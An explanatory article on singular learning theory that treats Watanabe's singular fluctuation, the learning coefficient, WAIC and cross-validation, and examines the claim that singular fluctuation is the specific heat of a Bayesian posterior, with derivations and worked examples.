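# Singular fluctuation and specific heat in Bayesian learning

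## The posterior as a thermal system

Singular fluctuation, written ν, measures how much a model's fit to individual data points varies across the parameters that remain plausible after training. Sumio Watanabe defined it as part of singular learning theory, which describes Bayesian learning from large samples. The theory covers neural networks, mixture models and other models in which many different parameters make the same predictions. Singular fluctuation and the learning coefficient λ together determine such a model's average error on its training data and on new data.

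The theory shares its mathematics with statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the bulk properties of matter from the probabilities of its microscopic states. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, matches parameters to microscopic states, the loss on the data to energy, and the posterior distribution to thermal equilibrium. Since a body in equilibrium has a specific heat, a Bayesian model should have one too, but writers disagree about which quantity it is. Plummer (2025), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, identifies it with ν, while others apply the name or the formula to the variance of the total loss, or to a rate of improvement with sample size.

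### Energy, temperature and free energy

The data are n points x₁, …, xₙ drawn independently from an unknown distribution q(x). A model p(x|w) gives a probability density over x for each value of a parameter w, a list of d real numbers. The likelihood of w is the product of p(xᵢ|w) over the data points. The prior φ(w) is a probability density over parameters that the user fixes before seeing the data. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is the likelihood times the prior, rescaled to integrate to one over w.

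Write ℓᵢ(w) = log p(xᵢ|w) for the log likelihood of data point i. The total energy is minus the sum of these terms:

H(w) = −Σᵢ ℓᵢ(w)

The likelihood is then exp(−H(w)), and a parameter with low energy is one that fits the data well. Raising the likelihood to a power β > 0 before applying Bayes' rule gives the tempered posterior:

p_β(w) = φ(w) exp(−βH(w)) / Z(β), where Z(β) = ∫ φ(w) exp(−βH(w)) dw

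This is Boltzmann's formula for a body at temperature T, where the power β is the inverse temperature 1/T in units that set Boltzmann's constant to one. The prior corresponds to the density of states. The normalizing constant Z(β) is the partition function, and at β = 1 it equals the marginal likelihood, the density that the model and prior together give to the whole data set.

At β = 1 the tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior. As β falls towards zero it approaches the prior, and as β grows without limit it concentrates on the parameters of maximum likelihood. The function H stays the same throughout. Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, uses tempering as a probe because it changes only how heavily the likelihood counts. For example, in a regression with normal noise of fixed variance, tempering by β has the same effect on the posterior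 as dividing the assumed noise variance by β.

The free energy is F(β) = −(1/β) log Z(β). Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, instead defines it as −log Z(β). The two definitions agree at β = 1, but their derivatives there differ. The derivatives below are those of −log Z(β), which equals βF(β).

### The fluctuation identity

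Let ⟨·⟩ stand for an average over the tempered posterior. Differentiating once brings down a factor of H inside the integral, and differentiating again brings down another:

−(d/dβ) log Z(β) = (1/Z(β)) ∫ H(w) φ(w) exp(−βH(w)) dw = ⟨H⟩

−(d²/dβ²) log Z(β) = d⟨H⟩/dβ = −(⟨H²⟩ − ⟨H⟩²) = −Var(H)

So the first derivative is the mean energy and the second is minus its variance. The heat capacity follows:

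C = β² Var(H) = −β² d⟨H⟩/dβ

Because T = 1/β, the right-hand side is d⟨H⟩/dT, the rate at which the mean energy rises with temperature. The minus sign in the second derivative is necessary because a variance cannot be negative and the mean energy falls as β rises. Plummer includes it in the background formula for C but omits it from the next proposition, which concerns free-energy curvature.

The derivation works for any H, provided the integrals converge and can be differentiated under the integral sign, so it holds for a neural network as well as for a straight-line fit. Plummer proves more generally that the β-derivative of the average of any function f(w) equals the posterior covariance of f with the total log likelihood. Setting f = H gives the identity above.

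The heat capacity of a physical body is the heat needed to warm it by one degree, and its specific heat is the heat capacity divided by its mass. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4,184 joules. A statistical model has no mass, and the literature on Bayesian learning uses both names for C. Gibbs and Einstein independently found the physical form of the identity, which connects two ways of measuring heat capacity. One can warm a body slightly and record how much energy it absorbs, or hold it at a constant temperature and record how much its energy fluctuates. For a Bayesian model, one can likewise sample at two nearby values of β and compare the mean losses, or sample at a single β and compute the variance of the loss.

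### One half for each quadratic direction

The standard benchmark comes from an energy that is quadratic in every direction. Suppose that H = H₀ + ½ Σⱼ aⱼuⱼ², with d coordinates uⱼ and positive constants aⱼ, and that the prior is flat over the region that matters. Under the weight exp(−βH) each uⱼ is normal with mean zero and variance 1/(βaⱼ). The term ½aⱼuⱼ² then has mean 1/(2β) and variance 1/(2β²), whatever the value of aⱼ. Adding up the d independent terms gives

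⟨H⟩ = H₀ + d/(2β), Var(H) = d/(2β²), C = d/2

Stiff and soft directions contribute equally to the heat capacity, which does not depend on temperature. This is the equipartition theorem in physics, and LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, give the matching value of K/2 for a free particle in K dimensions. The same result appears in statistics. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013), in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, note that in large samples, under standard conditions, the total log likelihood of a parameter vector drawn from the posterior is a constant minus half a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom, where d is the number of parameters. Its mean is therefore d/2 below the maximum, and its variance is d/2.

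This is why a specific heat looks like a count of parameters. This interpretation holds only while the data, not the prior, set the width of the posterior. If H has finite variance under the prior, C goes to zero as β does, because the factor β² vanishes.

### Regular and singular models

Whether the quadratic picture applies in large samples depends on the average loss, L(w) = −∫ q(x) log p(x|w) dx, which is the expected loss of parameter w on one new data point. Its minimum is L₀. Watanabe calls a model regular at the truth if a single parameter attains L₀ and the matrix of second derivatives of L there is positive definite, so that the loss curves upward in every direction. Otherwise the model is singular. Separately, q is realizable if some parameter reproduces it exactly. If none does, the model is misspecified.

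A normal distribution with unknown mean θ and known variance 1 is a regular model. If the true mean is θ₀, then L(θ) = L₀ + ½(θ − θ₀)², a parabola with one lowest point. If the true variance of the data is 4, the model is misspecified but still regular.

A model with only two parameters can be singular. Suppose a normal distribution has mean ab and variance 1, and the true mean is 0. The excess loss is ½a²b², which is zero along both axes of the (a, b) plane, so the best parameters form a cross. At the centre of the cross, the loss has no curvature in any direction. A neural network with more hidden units than it needs is singular for a similar reason, since setting either the incoming or the outgoing weights of a surplus unit to zero removes its effect. A model can also be singular when every parameter value gives a different prediction. For example, a normal distribution with mean w³ and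 variance 1 is regular when the true mean is 1 but singular when the true mean is 0, because the excess loss is then ½w⁶, which has no curvature at w = 0.

The learning coefficient λ shows how such flatness affects the free energy. Averaged over data sets, the free energy in Watanabe's theory has the expansion

E[F(β)] = nL₀ + (λ/β) log n − ((m − 1)/β) log log n + O(1)

where m is a positive integer called the multiplicity, and O(1) stands for terms that stay bounded as n grows. The first term is the loss of the best parameter. The λ log n term is the price of having to find that parameter, and at β = 1 a rough argument gives its size: it is minus the logarithm of the prior probability of the region where the excess loss is below about 1/n. In a regular model the region has a width of order n^(−1/2) in each of d directions. Its volume is of order n^(−d/2), which gives λ = d/2 and m = 1.

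For the cross, with a flat prior on the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1, the condition ½a²b² < 1/n is equivalent to |ab| < s, where s = √(2/n). The area of that region is 4s(1 + log(1/s)), which is of order n^(−1/2) log n for large n. Minus its logarithm is ½ log n − log log n plus a constant, so λ = ½ and m = 2, whereas a regular model with two parameters would have λ = 1. Watanabe reports that, in general, a best parameter with a degenerate matrix of second derivatives makes λ less than d/2 as long as the prior is positive there.

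The expansion requires technical conditions, including a bounded parameter space and an analytic loss. It also requires that, near the best parameters, the mean excess loss on a data point be at least some fixed multiple of the mean square of that excess loss. This last condition ordinarily holds in realizable or regular cases, but it may fail when a model is both singular and misspecified.

### Four errors

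A posterior can make predictions in two ways. The Bayes method averages the density p(x|w) over the posterior and predicts with the average. The Gibbs method takes a single random parameter from the posterior and predicts with that. Either method has an error on the training data and an error on new data, which makes four in all. Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, defines them for the realizable case, with X a new data point and E_X the average over it:

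- Bayes generalization error: E_X[ log q(X) − log⟨p(X|w)⟩ ]
- Bayes training error: (1/n) Σᵢ [ log q(xᵢ) − log⟨p(xᵢ|w)⟩ ]
- Gibbs generalization error: ⟨ E_X[ log q(X) − log p(X|w) ] ⟩
- Gibbs training error: ⟨ (1/n) Σᵢ [ log q(xᵢ) − log p(xᵢ|w) ] ⟩

For a misspecified model, the density at the best parameter replaces q. Dropping the log q terms turns each error into the corresponding loss. The Gibbs error differs from the Bayes error only in averaging over the posterior after taking the logarithm instead of before. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithm, so the Gibbs error is never below the Bayes error on the same data.

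In a regular, realizable model at β = 1, the average errors for large n are d/(2n) for Bayes generalization, −d/(2n) for Bayes training, d/n for Gibbs generalization and 0 for Gibbs training, to order 1/n. The Bayes training error is negative because the posterior adapts to chance features of the sample, which makes its averaged prediction fit the training data slightly better than the true distribution does. Watanabe proved that for singular models, λ and ν together replace d in the four formulas.

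One of these quantities has already appeared in the thermal picture. The mean energy ⟨H⟩ is n times the Gibbs training loss, so C measures how that loss responds to temperature. (Watanabe writes the Gibbs training loss as the first derivative of −log Z(β), and leaves out the factor n.)

### Fixed data, then an average

In all the β-derivatives above, the data stay fixed and only the parameter fluctuates. Physicists call such fixed randomness quenched disorder, and LaMont and Wiggins treat the observations this way. The usual physical counterpart is a spin glass, a magnet whose atoms interact with random strengths that do not change while the atoms' magnetic moments flip. Physicists compute a thermal average for a given set of strengths, then average the result over many sets.

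The logarithm of Z(β) is taken before averaging over data sets. Averaging first would give a different function of β, with different derivatives. Var(H) measures how H varies over the posterior for a fixed data set, which is different from how the loss varies between data sets. In the normal model with unknown mean and a flat prior, the posterior variance of H at β = 1 is ½ for every data set. When the model is correct, the lowest attainable value of H has variance (n − 1)/2 across data sets of size n.

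For a general model, C varies between data sets. Singular fluctuation is defined as an average over data sets in the limit of large n, so a fair comparison requires averaging C over data sets too.

### The covariance matrix and its two sums

For a fixed data set, the fluctuations of the individual log likelihoods form an n × n matrix with entries

Wᵢⱼ = Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

where the covariance is over the tempered posterior. Iba (2023), in *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators*, studies this matrix at β = 1 and traces it to earlier work on the sensitivity of Bayesian models, by Bradlow and Zaslavsky in 1997 and by MacEachern and Peruggia in 2002. Its entries have a direct meaning there. If data point i counts slightly more than once in the likelihood, the posterior mean of ℓⱼ changes at the rate Wᵢⱼ.

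Two sums over this matrix matter. The diagonal entries are the variances of the single log likelihoods, and they add up to the functional variance V. All the entries together add up to the variance of Σᵢ ℓᵢ, which is Var(H), because changing the sign of a quantity does not change its variance. Hence

Var(H) = V + (the sum of Wᵢⱼ over all pairs with i ≠ j)

The normal model with unknown mean shows how much V and Var(H) can differ. With a flat prior and β = 1, the posterior for θ is normal around the sample mean with variance 1/n. If rᵢ is xᵢ minus the sample mean, then Wᵢⱼ = rᵢrⱼ/n + 1/(2n²). For two data points, at −1 and 1, each diagonal entry is 5/8 and each off-diagonal entry is −3/8. The diagonal entries sum to V = 1.25, while all four entries sum to Var(H) = 0.5.

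The covariance is negative because moving θ to the right improves the fit to the point at 1 and worsens the fit to the point at −1. Near the best fit, these changes cancel to first order in the total log likelihood, but each point's own log likelihood still changes to first order. With more data, the total variance stays at ½ because the rᵢ always sum to zero. Gelman and colleagues give the exact formula for the diagonal sum, which tends to 1 if the model is correct.

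Statisticians used both sums to count parameters before anyone argued about specific heat. Gelman and colleagues describe a version of the deviance information criterion, a score for comparing Bayesian models, that uses 2 Var(H) as the effective number of parameters. The widely applicable information criterion, WAIC, uses V with no factor of two. In a linear model with normal noise of known variance, a flat prior and plenty of data, 2 Var(H) and V are both about d. Gelman and colleagues call V more stable because it is a sum of variances computed separately for each data point.

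The dispute over specific heat concerns these two sums. Singular fluctuation is the large-sample limit of (β/2)E[V], which uses only the diagonal of the covariance matrix. The heat capacity is β² Var(H), which uses the whole matrix. At β = 1 the two numbers agree on average only if the covariances between different data points cancel half of the diagonal sum. In the normal model this happens as n grows, and both numbers equal d/2 = ½ in the limit.

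## How singular fluctuation sets the gap between training and generalization error

For large samples, a Bayesian model's average loss on new data exceeds its average loss on the training data by 2ν/n. The constant ν comes from the functional variance V, the diagonal sum of the covariance matrix:

ν(β) = lim (β/2) E[V] as n → ∞

The value of ν may depend on β because the posterior does. In 2007 Watanabe introduced ν in an equivalent way, as the limit of βn times the average difference between the Gibbs and Bayes training errors. Together with the learning coefficient λ, it fixes the large-sample averages of all four errors:

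| Average error, times n | Limit for any β | Limit at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes generalization | (λ − ν)/β + ν | λ |
| Bayes training | (λ − ν)/β − ν | λ − 2ν |
| Gibbs generalization | λ/β + ν | λ + ν |
| Gibbs training | λ/β − ν | λ − ν |

Both sides of the dispute over specific heat start from these formulas. For both Bayes and Gibbs prediction, the generalization error is higher than the training error by 2ν/n. The Gibbs error is higher than the Bayes error by ν/(βn) on both new and training data, so ν also measures how much averaging predictions over the posterior reduces error.

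At β = 1, the terms in ν cancel from the Bayes generalization error, leaving λ/n. Watanabe's 2024 review explains why. With the ordinary posterior, the predicted density of the next data point is the marginal likelihood of n + 1 points divided by that of n points. The average loss on that point therefore equals the increase in the average free energy, whose λ log n term grows by about λ/n with each new point. To this order, two models with the same λ and the same lowest loss L₀ predict new data equally well at β = 1, even if the one with the larger ν fits its training data better. At any other temperature, or under the Gibbs method, ν also affects the error on new data.

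### Why the gap is a variance

Suppose one data point x has an adjustable weight α in the posterior, while every other point keeps the weight β. At α = 0 the point is new to the model, and at α = β it is an ordinary training point. The fluctuation identity applies to this weight as it does to the temperature, so as α rises, the posterior average of the loss on x falls at a rate equal to the posterior variance of log p(x|w). If that variance barely changes between α = 0 and α = β, the loss falls by about β times the variance. Averaging over data sets gives a gap of βE[V]/n between the two Gibbs losses, which equals 2ν/n.

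The Bayes losses have the same gap. The Bayes loss on x is how much −log Z rises when the weight of x rises by one. The weight goes from 0 to 1 for a new point and from β to β + 1 for a training point. The rise in −log Z is smaller for the training point, again by about β times the variance.

Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, turns this argument into a proof using a generating function, the average of −log Z as a function of α. The proof requires the function's third derivative to be small compared with the errors, and its derivatives to be nearly the same for n and n − 1 points. Because the proof uses no geometry, it cannot show that V converges to a finite limit or how λ enters the errors.

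### The energy near the best parameters

Those results depend on the shape of the loss near its minimum. Let K(w) = L(w) − L₀ be the excess loss, where L₀ is the minimum loss, and let p₀ be the density shared by the parameters that minimize the loss. For a data point x, the log density ratio f(x, w) = log p₀(x) − log p(x|w) is the excess loss on that point, and its mean over x is K(w).

In a singular model no quadratic function approximates K. Watanabe instead uses a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, the resolution of singularities. It provides new coordinates u in which the excess loss is a product of even powers, K = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d). Write r(u) for the square root of this product, with coordinates chosen so that r is not negative. Under a condition discussed below, f(x, w) is also divisible by r(u), so f(x, w) = a(x, u) r(u) for some well-behaved function a. The total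 energy of the data, measured from its value at a best parameter, is then

Σᵢ f(xᵢ, w) = n r(u)² − √n r(u) ξₙ(u), where ξₙ(u) = (1/√n) Σᵢ (r(u) − a(xᵢ, u))

The function ξₙ carries the chance features of the sample. By the central limit theorem it approaches a Gaussian process ξ(u), a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Setting t = n r(u)² gives the energy the form

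t − √t ξ(u)

in which n no longer appears. The variable t is n times the excess loss on new data, and √t ξ is the part of the fit that comes from chance. The prior contributes a factor t^(λ−1), because the prior probability of an excess loss below ε shrinks like ε^λ, up to logarithms. In the limit, the posterior weight at a given u is therefore proportional to t^(λ−1) exp(−βt + β√t ξ(u)).

For large n, n times the Gibbs generalization error is ⟨t⟩ and n times the Gibbs training error is ⟨t − √t ξ⟩, so the scaled gap is ⟨√t ξ⟩. Two integrations by parts express these averages in terms of λ and ν.

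Integrating by parts over t gives

2⟨t⟩ − ⟨√t ξ⟩ = 2λ/β

The left-hand side is n times the sum of the two Gibbs errors. The equation holds for every function ξ, so in the limit this quantity is the same for every data set, and if one error is larger for a particular data set, the other is smaller by the same amount.

The integration over ξ uses a property of the standard normal distribution: if g is a standard normal variable, then E[g F(g)] = E[F′(g)] for any smooth function F that does not grow too fast. The process ξ(u) is a sum of independent standard normal variables multiplied by fixed functions of u. Differentiating a posterior average with respect to one of those variables brings down a factor of β√t from the exponent. Differentiating the normalizing constant as well subtracts a product of averages, and a variance results:

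E⟨√t ξ⟩ = β E[ ⟨t a(X, u)²⟩ − ⟨√t a(X, u)⟩² ]

Since √t a(X, u) equals √n f(X, w), the right-hand side is βn times the posterior variance of the log likelihood at a single point, which tends to βE[V], or 2ν. Combining this with the equation for the sum gives λ/β + ν for the Gibbs generalization error and λ/β − ν for the Gibbs training error. The Bayes errors follow from expanding the logarithm of the averaged density to second order, which subtracts half the posterior variance from each Gibbs error, or ν/β after multiplying by n.

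The normal model with unknown mean θ and variance 1 is a simple example. With a flat prior, a true mean of 0 and a sample mean of x̄, the tempered posterior is normal around x̄ with variance 1/(βn). Multiplied by n, the Gibbs generalization error is ½(1/β + nx̄²) and the Gibbs training error is ½(1/β − nx̄²). They add up to 1/β for every sample, as they should when λ = ½. Their difference is nx̄², which averages 1, so ν = ½. This difference varies widely between samples and is nearly zero when x̄ is close to 0, but βV is close to 1 in every large sample. βV therefore gives the average gap, but not the gap for a particular data set.

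The derivation also shows why ν is harder to calculate than λ, which depends only on the average excess loss and the prior. Calculating ν also requires the covariance of ξ between different best parameters, which describes how their neighbourhoods respond to the same data. Watanabe points out that two learning problems have the same λ and ν if their log density ratios have the same means and covariances. Neither λ nor ν depends on the choice of coordinates.

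### Equations of state and WAIC

In practice nobody knows λ or ν for the problem at hand, since both depend on the unknown distribution q. The four limits contain only these two unknowns, however, so one can eliminate both. In 2007 Watanabe obtained

E[Bayes generalization error] − E[Bayes training error] = 2β (E[Gibbs training error] − E[Bayes training error]) + o(1/n)

where o(1/n) stands for terms that shrink faster than 1/n. The Gibbs generalization error exceeds the Gibbs training error by the same right-hand side. Watanabe named these relations the equations of state, because they hold for any true distribution, model and prior that satisfy the theory's conditions. In physics, an equation of state such as the ideal gas law connects measurable properties of a body in equilibrium. The generality has a price, which Watanabe states: the equations reveal nothing about the singularities of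 a particular model. That information is in λ and ν.

Replacing the difference between the two training errors with the functional variance gives a simpler form, this time for losses:

E[Bayes generalization loss] = E[Bayes training loss] + (β/n) E[V] + o(1/n)

Everything on the right is the average of something a user can compute. The widely applicable information criterion is that computable quantity for a single data set:

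WAIC = Bayes training loss + βV/n

Generalization loss can be estimated by drawing parameters from the posterior and evaluating the log likelihood of every data point at each draw. The Bayes training loss is computed from each point's likelihood averaged over the draws, and V from the variance of each point's log likelihood across the draws. Adding βV/n to the Bayes training loss gives an estimate of the Bayes generalization loss, and adding it to the Gibbs training loss gives the corresponding Gibbs estimate. The calculation doesn't require the number of parameters or a matrix of second derivatives.

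Watanabe tested the first equation in the same 2007 paper, using reduced-rank regression. This model predicts six outputs from six inputs through H hidden units, with no nonlinearity, so the fitted map is a product of two matrices and has rank at most H. The true map had rank 3. Each training set had 500 points, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, β was 1 and the prior was very broad. For each H from 1 to 6, Watanabe averaged over 25 training sets. He sampled the posterior with the Metropolis method, a random walk that accepts or rejects each proposed step. He discarded the first 5,000 steps, then collected 2,000 parameters, one every 200 steps.

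These are the averages, with standard deviations across training sets in brackets. WAIC is shown as an error, with the loss of the true distribution subtracted.

| Hidden units H | Predicted error λ/n | Bayes generalization error | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 6.2153 (0.0340) | 6.2142 (0.2305) |
| 2 | none | 3.0132 (0.1181) | 2.9936 (0.2257) |
| 3 | 0.0270 | 0.0284 (0.0074) | 0.0251 (0.0069) |
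| 4 | 0.0300 | 0.0308 (0.0077) | 0.0272 (0.0082) |
| 5 | 0.0320 | 0.0330 (0.0084) | 0.0302 (0.0087) |
| 6 | 0.0340 | 0.0350 (0.0088) | 0.0314 (0.0098) |

With one or two hidden units the model cannot represent a map of rank 3, so the error is large. From H = 3 onwards the measured errors are within about 5% of λ/n. At H = 6 the two matrices have 72 entries, so the formula for regular models, d/(2n), would give 0.072, about twice the measured error.

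WAIC followed the generalization error across all six models and was lowest at the true rank. From H = 3 onwards its average was 9% to 12% too low. With only 25 training sets, this shortfall is about one standard error, so it is not evidence against the theory. WAIC is less reliable for a single training set, since its standard deviation at H = 3 was 0.007, more than twice the difference in average error between three and four hidden units. The published results omit the training errors, so they test the equation of state without giving a value for ν.

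### The link to cross-validation

Leave-one-out cross-validation also estimates the generalization loss. It forms the posterior from all but one of the n data points, measures the Bayes loss on the point left out, repeats this for every point, and averages the n losses. Its expectation is exactly the average generalization loss for training sets of n − 1 points.

In 2010 Watanabe proved that WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation agree closely on each large data set, and not just on average. The proof compares two Taylor series. Let

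c(α) = (1/n) Σᵢ log⟨p(xᵢ|w)^α⟩

where the average is over the posterior from all n points. The Bayes training loss is −c(1), and V/n is the second derivative c″(0). Dividing the posterior by p(xᵢ|w)^β removes point i from it, so the cross-validation loss can also be written in terms of c:

WAIC = −c(1) + βc″(0)

Cross-validation loss = c(−β) − c(1 − β)

Expanded around α = 0, both series begin with −c′(0) + (β − ½)c″(0). They first differ in the third-derivative term, by ½(β − β²)c‴(0), which is zero at β = 1. The k-th derivative at zero is of order n^(−k/2) for k from 2 to 4, so the two estimates differ by a term of order n^(−3/2) in general and n^(−2) at β = 1. The errors they estimate are larger, of order 1/n.

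The same paper shows that, at β = 1, the cross-validation error and the Bayes generalization error of the same data set add up to 2λ/n, plus a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/n. A data set that gives a poor posterior therefore tends to give a low cross-validation error. In the normal model above, n times the generalization error is about ½nx̄², and n times the WAIC error is about 1 − ½nx̄². When x̄ is far from the true mean, the generalization error is high and the WAIC error is low. Cross-validation and WAIC are both correct on average, but for a given model and prior, they deviate from their averages in the opposite direction to the generalization error on each data set.

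Watanabe checked these predictions on a small neural network with three inputs, three hidden tanh units, three outputs and 18 parameters. The data came from a network with one hidden unit, so the larger network was singular. Over 100 training sets of 200 points each, the average Bayes generalization error was 0.0264, compared with 0.0278 for WAIC and 0.0298 for cross-validation. WAIC had a correlation of 0.996 with cross-validation and −0.873 with the true generalization error. Watanabe estimated λ at about 5.6 and ν(1) at about 7.9. In a regular, realizable model with 18 parameters, both would be 9.

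Cross-validation and WAIC have different weaknesses. Computing cross-validation from a single set of posterior draws at β = 1 requires averaging 1/p(xᵢ|w) over the draws, and a few draws can dominate that average when a data point strongly influences the fit. WAIC avoids this average but relies on n being large. Watanabe adds that in regression, information criteria require only that the outputs be independent given the inputs, while cross-validation also requires the inputs to be independent.

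### Conditions for the limits

The theorems assume that the parameter space is bounded, as the free-energy expansion already requires, and has analytic boundaries. The log density ratio must be analytic in w and have enough finite moments, and all the best parameters must give the same density p₀. The prior must be a smooth positive function times an analytic one. Watanabe gives an example that breaks this condition, a prior proportional to exp(−1/‖w‖²) near a single true parameter at the origin. It vanishes there so fast that the errors may not scale as 1/n. Some models that break the analyticity condition are easy to repair. For example, a mixture of two fixed densities with weights a and 1 − a has a log density ratio that is not analytic at a = 0, but writing the weights as the squares of two coordinates on a circle makes it analytic.

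The remaining condition is the bound on the mean square of the excess loss, which the free-energy expansion also needs. In terms of f, there must be a constant c > 0 such that, near the best parameters,

E_X[f(X, w)] ≥ c E_X[f(X, w)²]

This bound lets us divide f by r(u) and obtain a finite Gaussian process. It holds in a realizable model because the mean of f is close to half its mean square when w is near a best parameter. It also holds in a regular model because both sides of the bound grow like the squared distance from the best parameter.

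Watanabe gave a singular, misspecified example where the condition fails. The model is a normal distribution in the plane, with variance 1 in each direction and its centre at (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)). The data come from the same distribution centred at the origin. The squared distance between the centres is a⁴ + 1, so the excess loss is a⁴/2 and the best parameter is a = 0. Near a = 0, the model's centre moves almost along a circle around the origin, so its predictions change in proportion to a while the average loss hardly changes. The mean of f is a⁴/2 and its mean square is about a².

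The main terms in the energy are na⁴/2 and −√n aξ₁, where ξ₁ is a standard normal variable. They balance when a is of order n^(−1/6), which makes the Gibbs generalization error of order n^(−2/3) instead of 1/n. V grows like n^(1/3), so ν is not finite and the four limits fail. The equations of state still hold, because the gap between training and generalization error and βE[V]/n both shrink like n^(−2/3) and agree to leading order. WAIC can therefore be correct on average even when ν is infinite.

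### Known values of ν

For regular models the answer is complete. Watanabe (2009), in *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case*, proved that the four limits hold for misspecified regular models with

λ = d/2 and ν = ½ tr(IJ⁻¹)

Here J is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss at the best parameter w₀, and I is the average, over the true distribution, of the products of the first derivatives of log p(x|w) at w₀. If the model is realizable, I equals J, the trace is d, and ν = d/2. ν does not depend on β in either case. The 2010 paper on cross-validation mistakenly omits the factor of ½ in one place. Its later formulas require the ½, and without it a realizable regular model would have ν = d.

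For a normal model that assumes a variance of 1 when the true variance is 4, I = 4 and J = 1, so ν = 2 while λ remains ½. At β = 1 the Bayes generalization error is still 1/(2n), but the gap between training and generalization error is 4/n instead of 1/n. Akaike's information criterion, which adds d/n to the training loss at the maximum-likelihood parameter, corrects for only a quarter of this gap. Takeuchi's criterion adds tr(IJ⁻¹)/n instead and corrects for all of it. Watanabe proved that βV matches the sample version of Takeuchi's trace to within order 1/n, although each differs from its limit by order n^(−1/2). WAIC thus makes the same correction without computing I or J.

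Exact values for singular models are much rarer. By 2010, several groups had worked out λ for singular models including neural networks, mixtures and reduced-rank regression, but Watanabe described ν as unknown for singular, realizable cases. *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (2009) describes the relation of ν to singularity theory as unknown, and *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) still calls the geometrical meaning of ν unknown.

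A few singular cases are simple enough to solve directly. At H = 3, the reduced-rank regression in the 2007 experiment has 36 parameters, but moving from any best parameter in 9 of the 36 directions leaves the predictions unchanged. In the other 27 directions it behaves as a regular model, so λ = ν = 27/2 = 13.5.

The singular fluctuation ν can also be found exactly for the normal model with mean ab and variance 1, whose best parameters form a cross when the true mean is 0. The likelihood depends on a and b only through their product η = ab. If a and b are uniform between −1 and 1, the prior density of η is ½ log(1/|η|). The posterior concentrates where |η| is of order n^(−1/2). There, log(1/|η|) is ½ log n plus a term that typically does not grow with n, so the prior becomes effectively flat. The posterior of η then approaches that of an ordinary normal mean, V tends to 1/β, and ν = ½ at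 every temperature. This value equals λ and is half of d/2. Convergence is slow because the corrections are of order 1/log n.

When the loss is flatter than quadratic in a single direction, ν changes with temperature. In *Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) studies one-dimensional models with a uniform prior and an excess loss that grows like w^(2k), and finds that ν depends only on k and β. In the regular case, k = 1, ν is ½ at every β because the noise moves the centre of a normal posterior without changing its width. For k = 2, as in a normal model with mean w² and true mean 0, λ is ¼ and numerical integration over ξ gives ν(1) as about 0.173. A closed form exists only when ξ is fixed at zero, and it gives 0.136. For k = 2, ν rises from 0.157 at β = ½ to 0.193 at β = 2.

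Simulations only partly support these results. For mixtures of two normal distributions with k = 2, Shirodkar estimated ν at four mixing weights and obtained values between 0.106 and 0.112, with uncertainties of 0.03 to 0.04. These similar values are consistent with the claim that ν does not depend on the weight, but all four are below 0.173. A separate simulation of the k = 2 model did agree with the numerical integral. For k = 3, where λ = 1/6, the simulated value was 0.274. So ν can be smaller than λ, as for k = 2, or larger, as for k = 3 and the small neural network above.

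## The case that singular fluctuation is the specific heat

The known values of ν follow no simple geometric rule. The learning coefficient does follow one, because it is the exponent that shows how fast the prior probability of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the permitted excess loss goes to zero. An equivalent definition uses the function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw

The largest value of z at which this function becomes infinite is −λ. For an excess loss of w^(2k) and a uniform prior between 0 and 1, the integral is 1/(2kz + 1), so λ = 1/(2k). *Statistical Learning Theory of Quasi-Regular Cases* (2011) gives the first concrete values of ν for a singular case. It describes λ as a well-known invariant in algebraic geometry and ν as a quantity that came out of learning theory.

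In episode 31 of the podcast AXRP (2024), the mathematician Daniel Murfet said that ν is much less understood than λ and lacks the kind of bounds known for λ. Researchers can estimate ν by sampling parameters near a trained network, but they have few exact values to check the estimates against.

In a December 2025 paper, revised in early 2026, Sean Plummer argues that ν is the curvature of the free energy with respect to inverse temperature, which would make it the statistical counterpart of specific heat. This would let us interpret ν without resolving singularities. It would also tie λ and ν to a single function, log Z(β). λ would set the function's leading dependence on the sample size, and ν would set its curvature in β.

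### What the identification would explain

The main attraction of treating singular fluctuation as the specific heat is that it offers an explanation of why WAIC works in singular models. Akaike's criterion uses the number of parameters, which is misleading when many are redundant. Plummer argues that WAIC works because it estimates a fluctuation rather than a dimension.

One of Plummer's examples is a model with a matrix parameterized as a product ABᵀ of two vectors. Multiplying A by a constant c and dividing B by c leaves the product unchanged. The coordinate s = ½(log‖A‖ − log‖B‖) measures this rescaling, and the posterior may spread widely along it. Since every log likelihood ℓᵢ stays the same as s changes, this spread adds nothing to V.

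Plummer therefore interprets V at β = 1, which averages 2ν in large samples, as the number of "effective predictive degrees of freedom". These are the directions in which the remaining parameter uncertainty still changes the predictions. The reduced-rank regression with three hidden units fits this interpretation, because its 2ν is 27, which equals the number of directions that affect its predictions.

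In other models, 2ν does not equal the number of directions. The normal model with variance fixed at 1 has one direction, but 2ν = 4 when the true variance is 4. The model with mean w² and true mean 0 also has one direction, but 2ν is about 0.35. So ν depends on both the number of directions and how strongly movement in each direction changes the individual log likelihoods.

In places Plummer goes further and describes ν as the extent to which non-identifiability leaves learning incomplete. This is hard to reconcile with the account of WAIC, in which a direction that never changes the predictions contributes nothing. In addition, a realizable regular model has ν = d/2 even though it has no directions near its best parameter that leave the predictions unchanged.

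To address part of this tension, Plummer defines a separate "geometric" fluctuation, equal to half the posterior variance of a chosen coordinate such as s, and uses only the log-likelihood version to predict generalization. The geometric version depends on the coordinate's units, so it cannot be another definition of ν.

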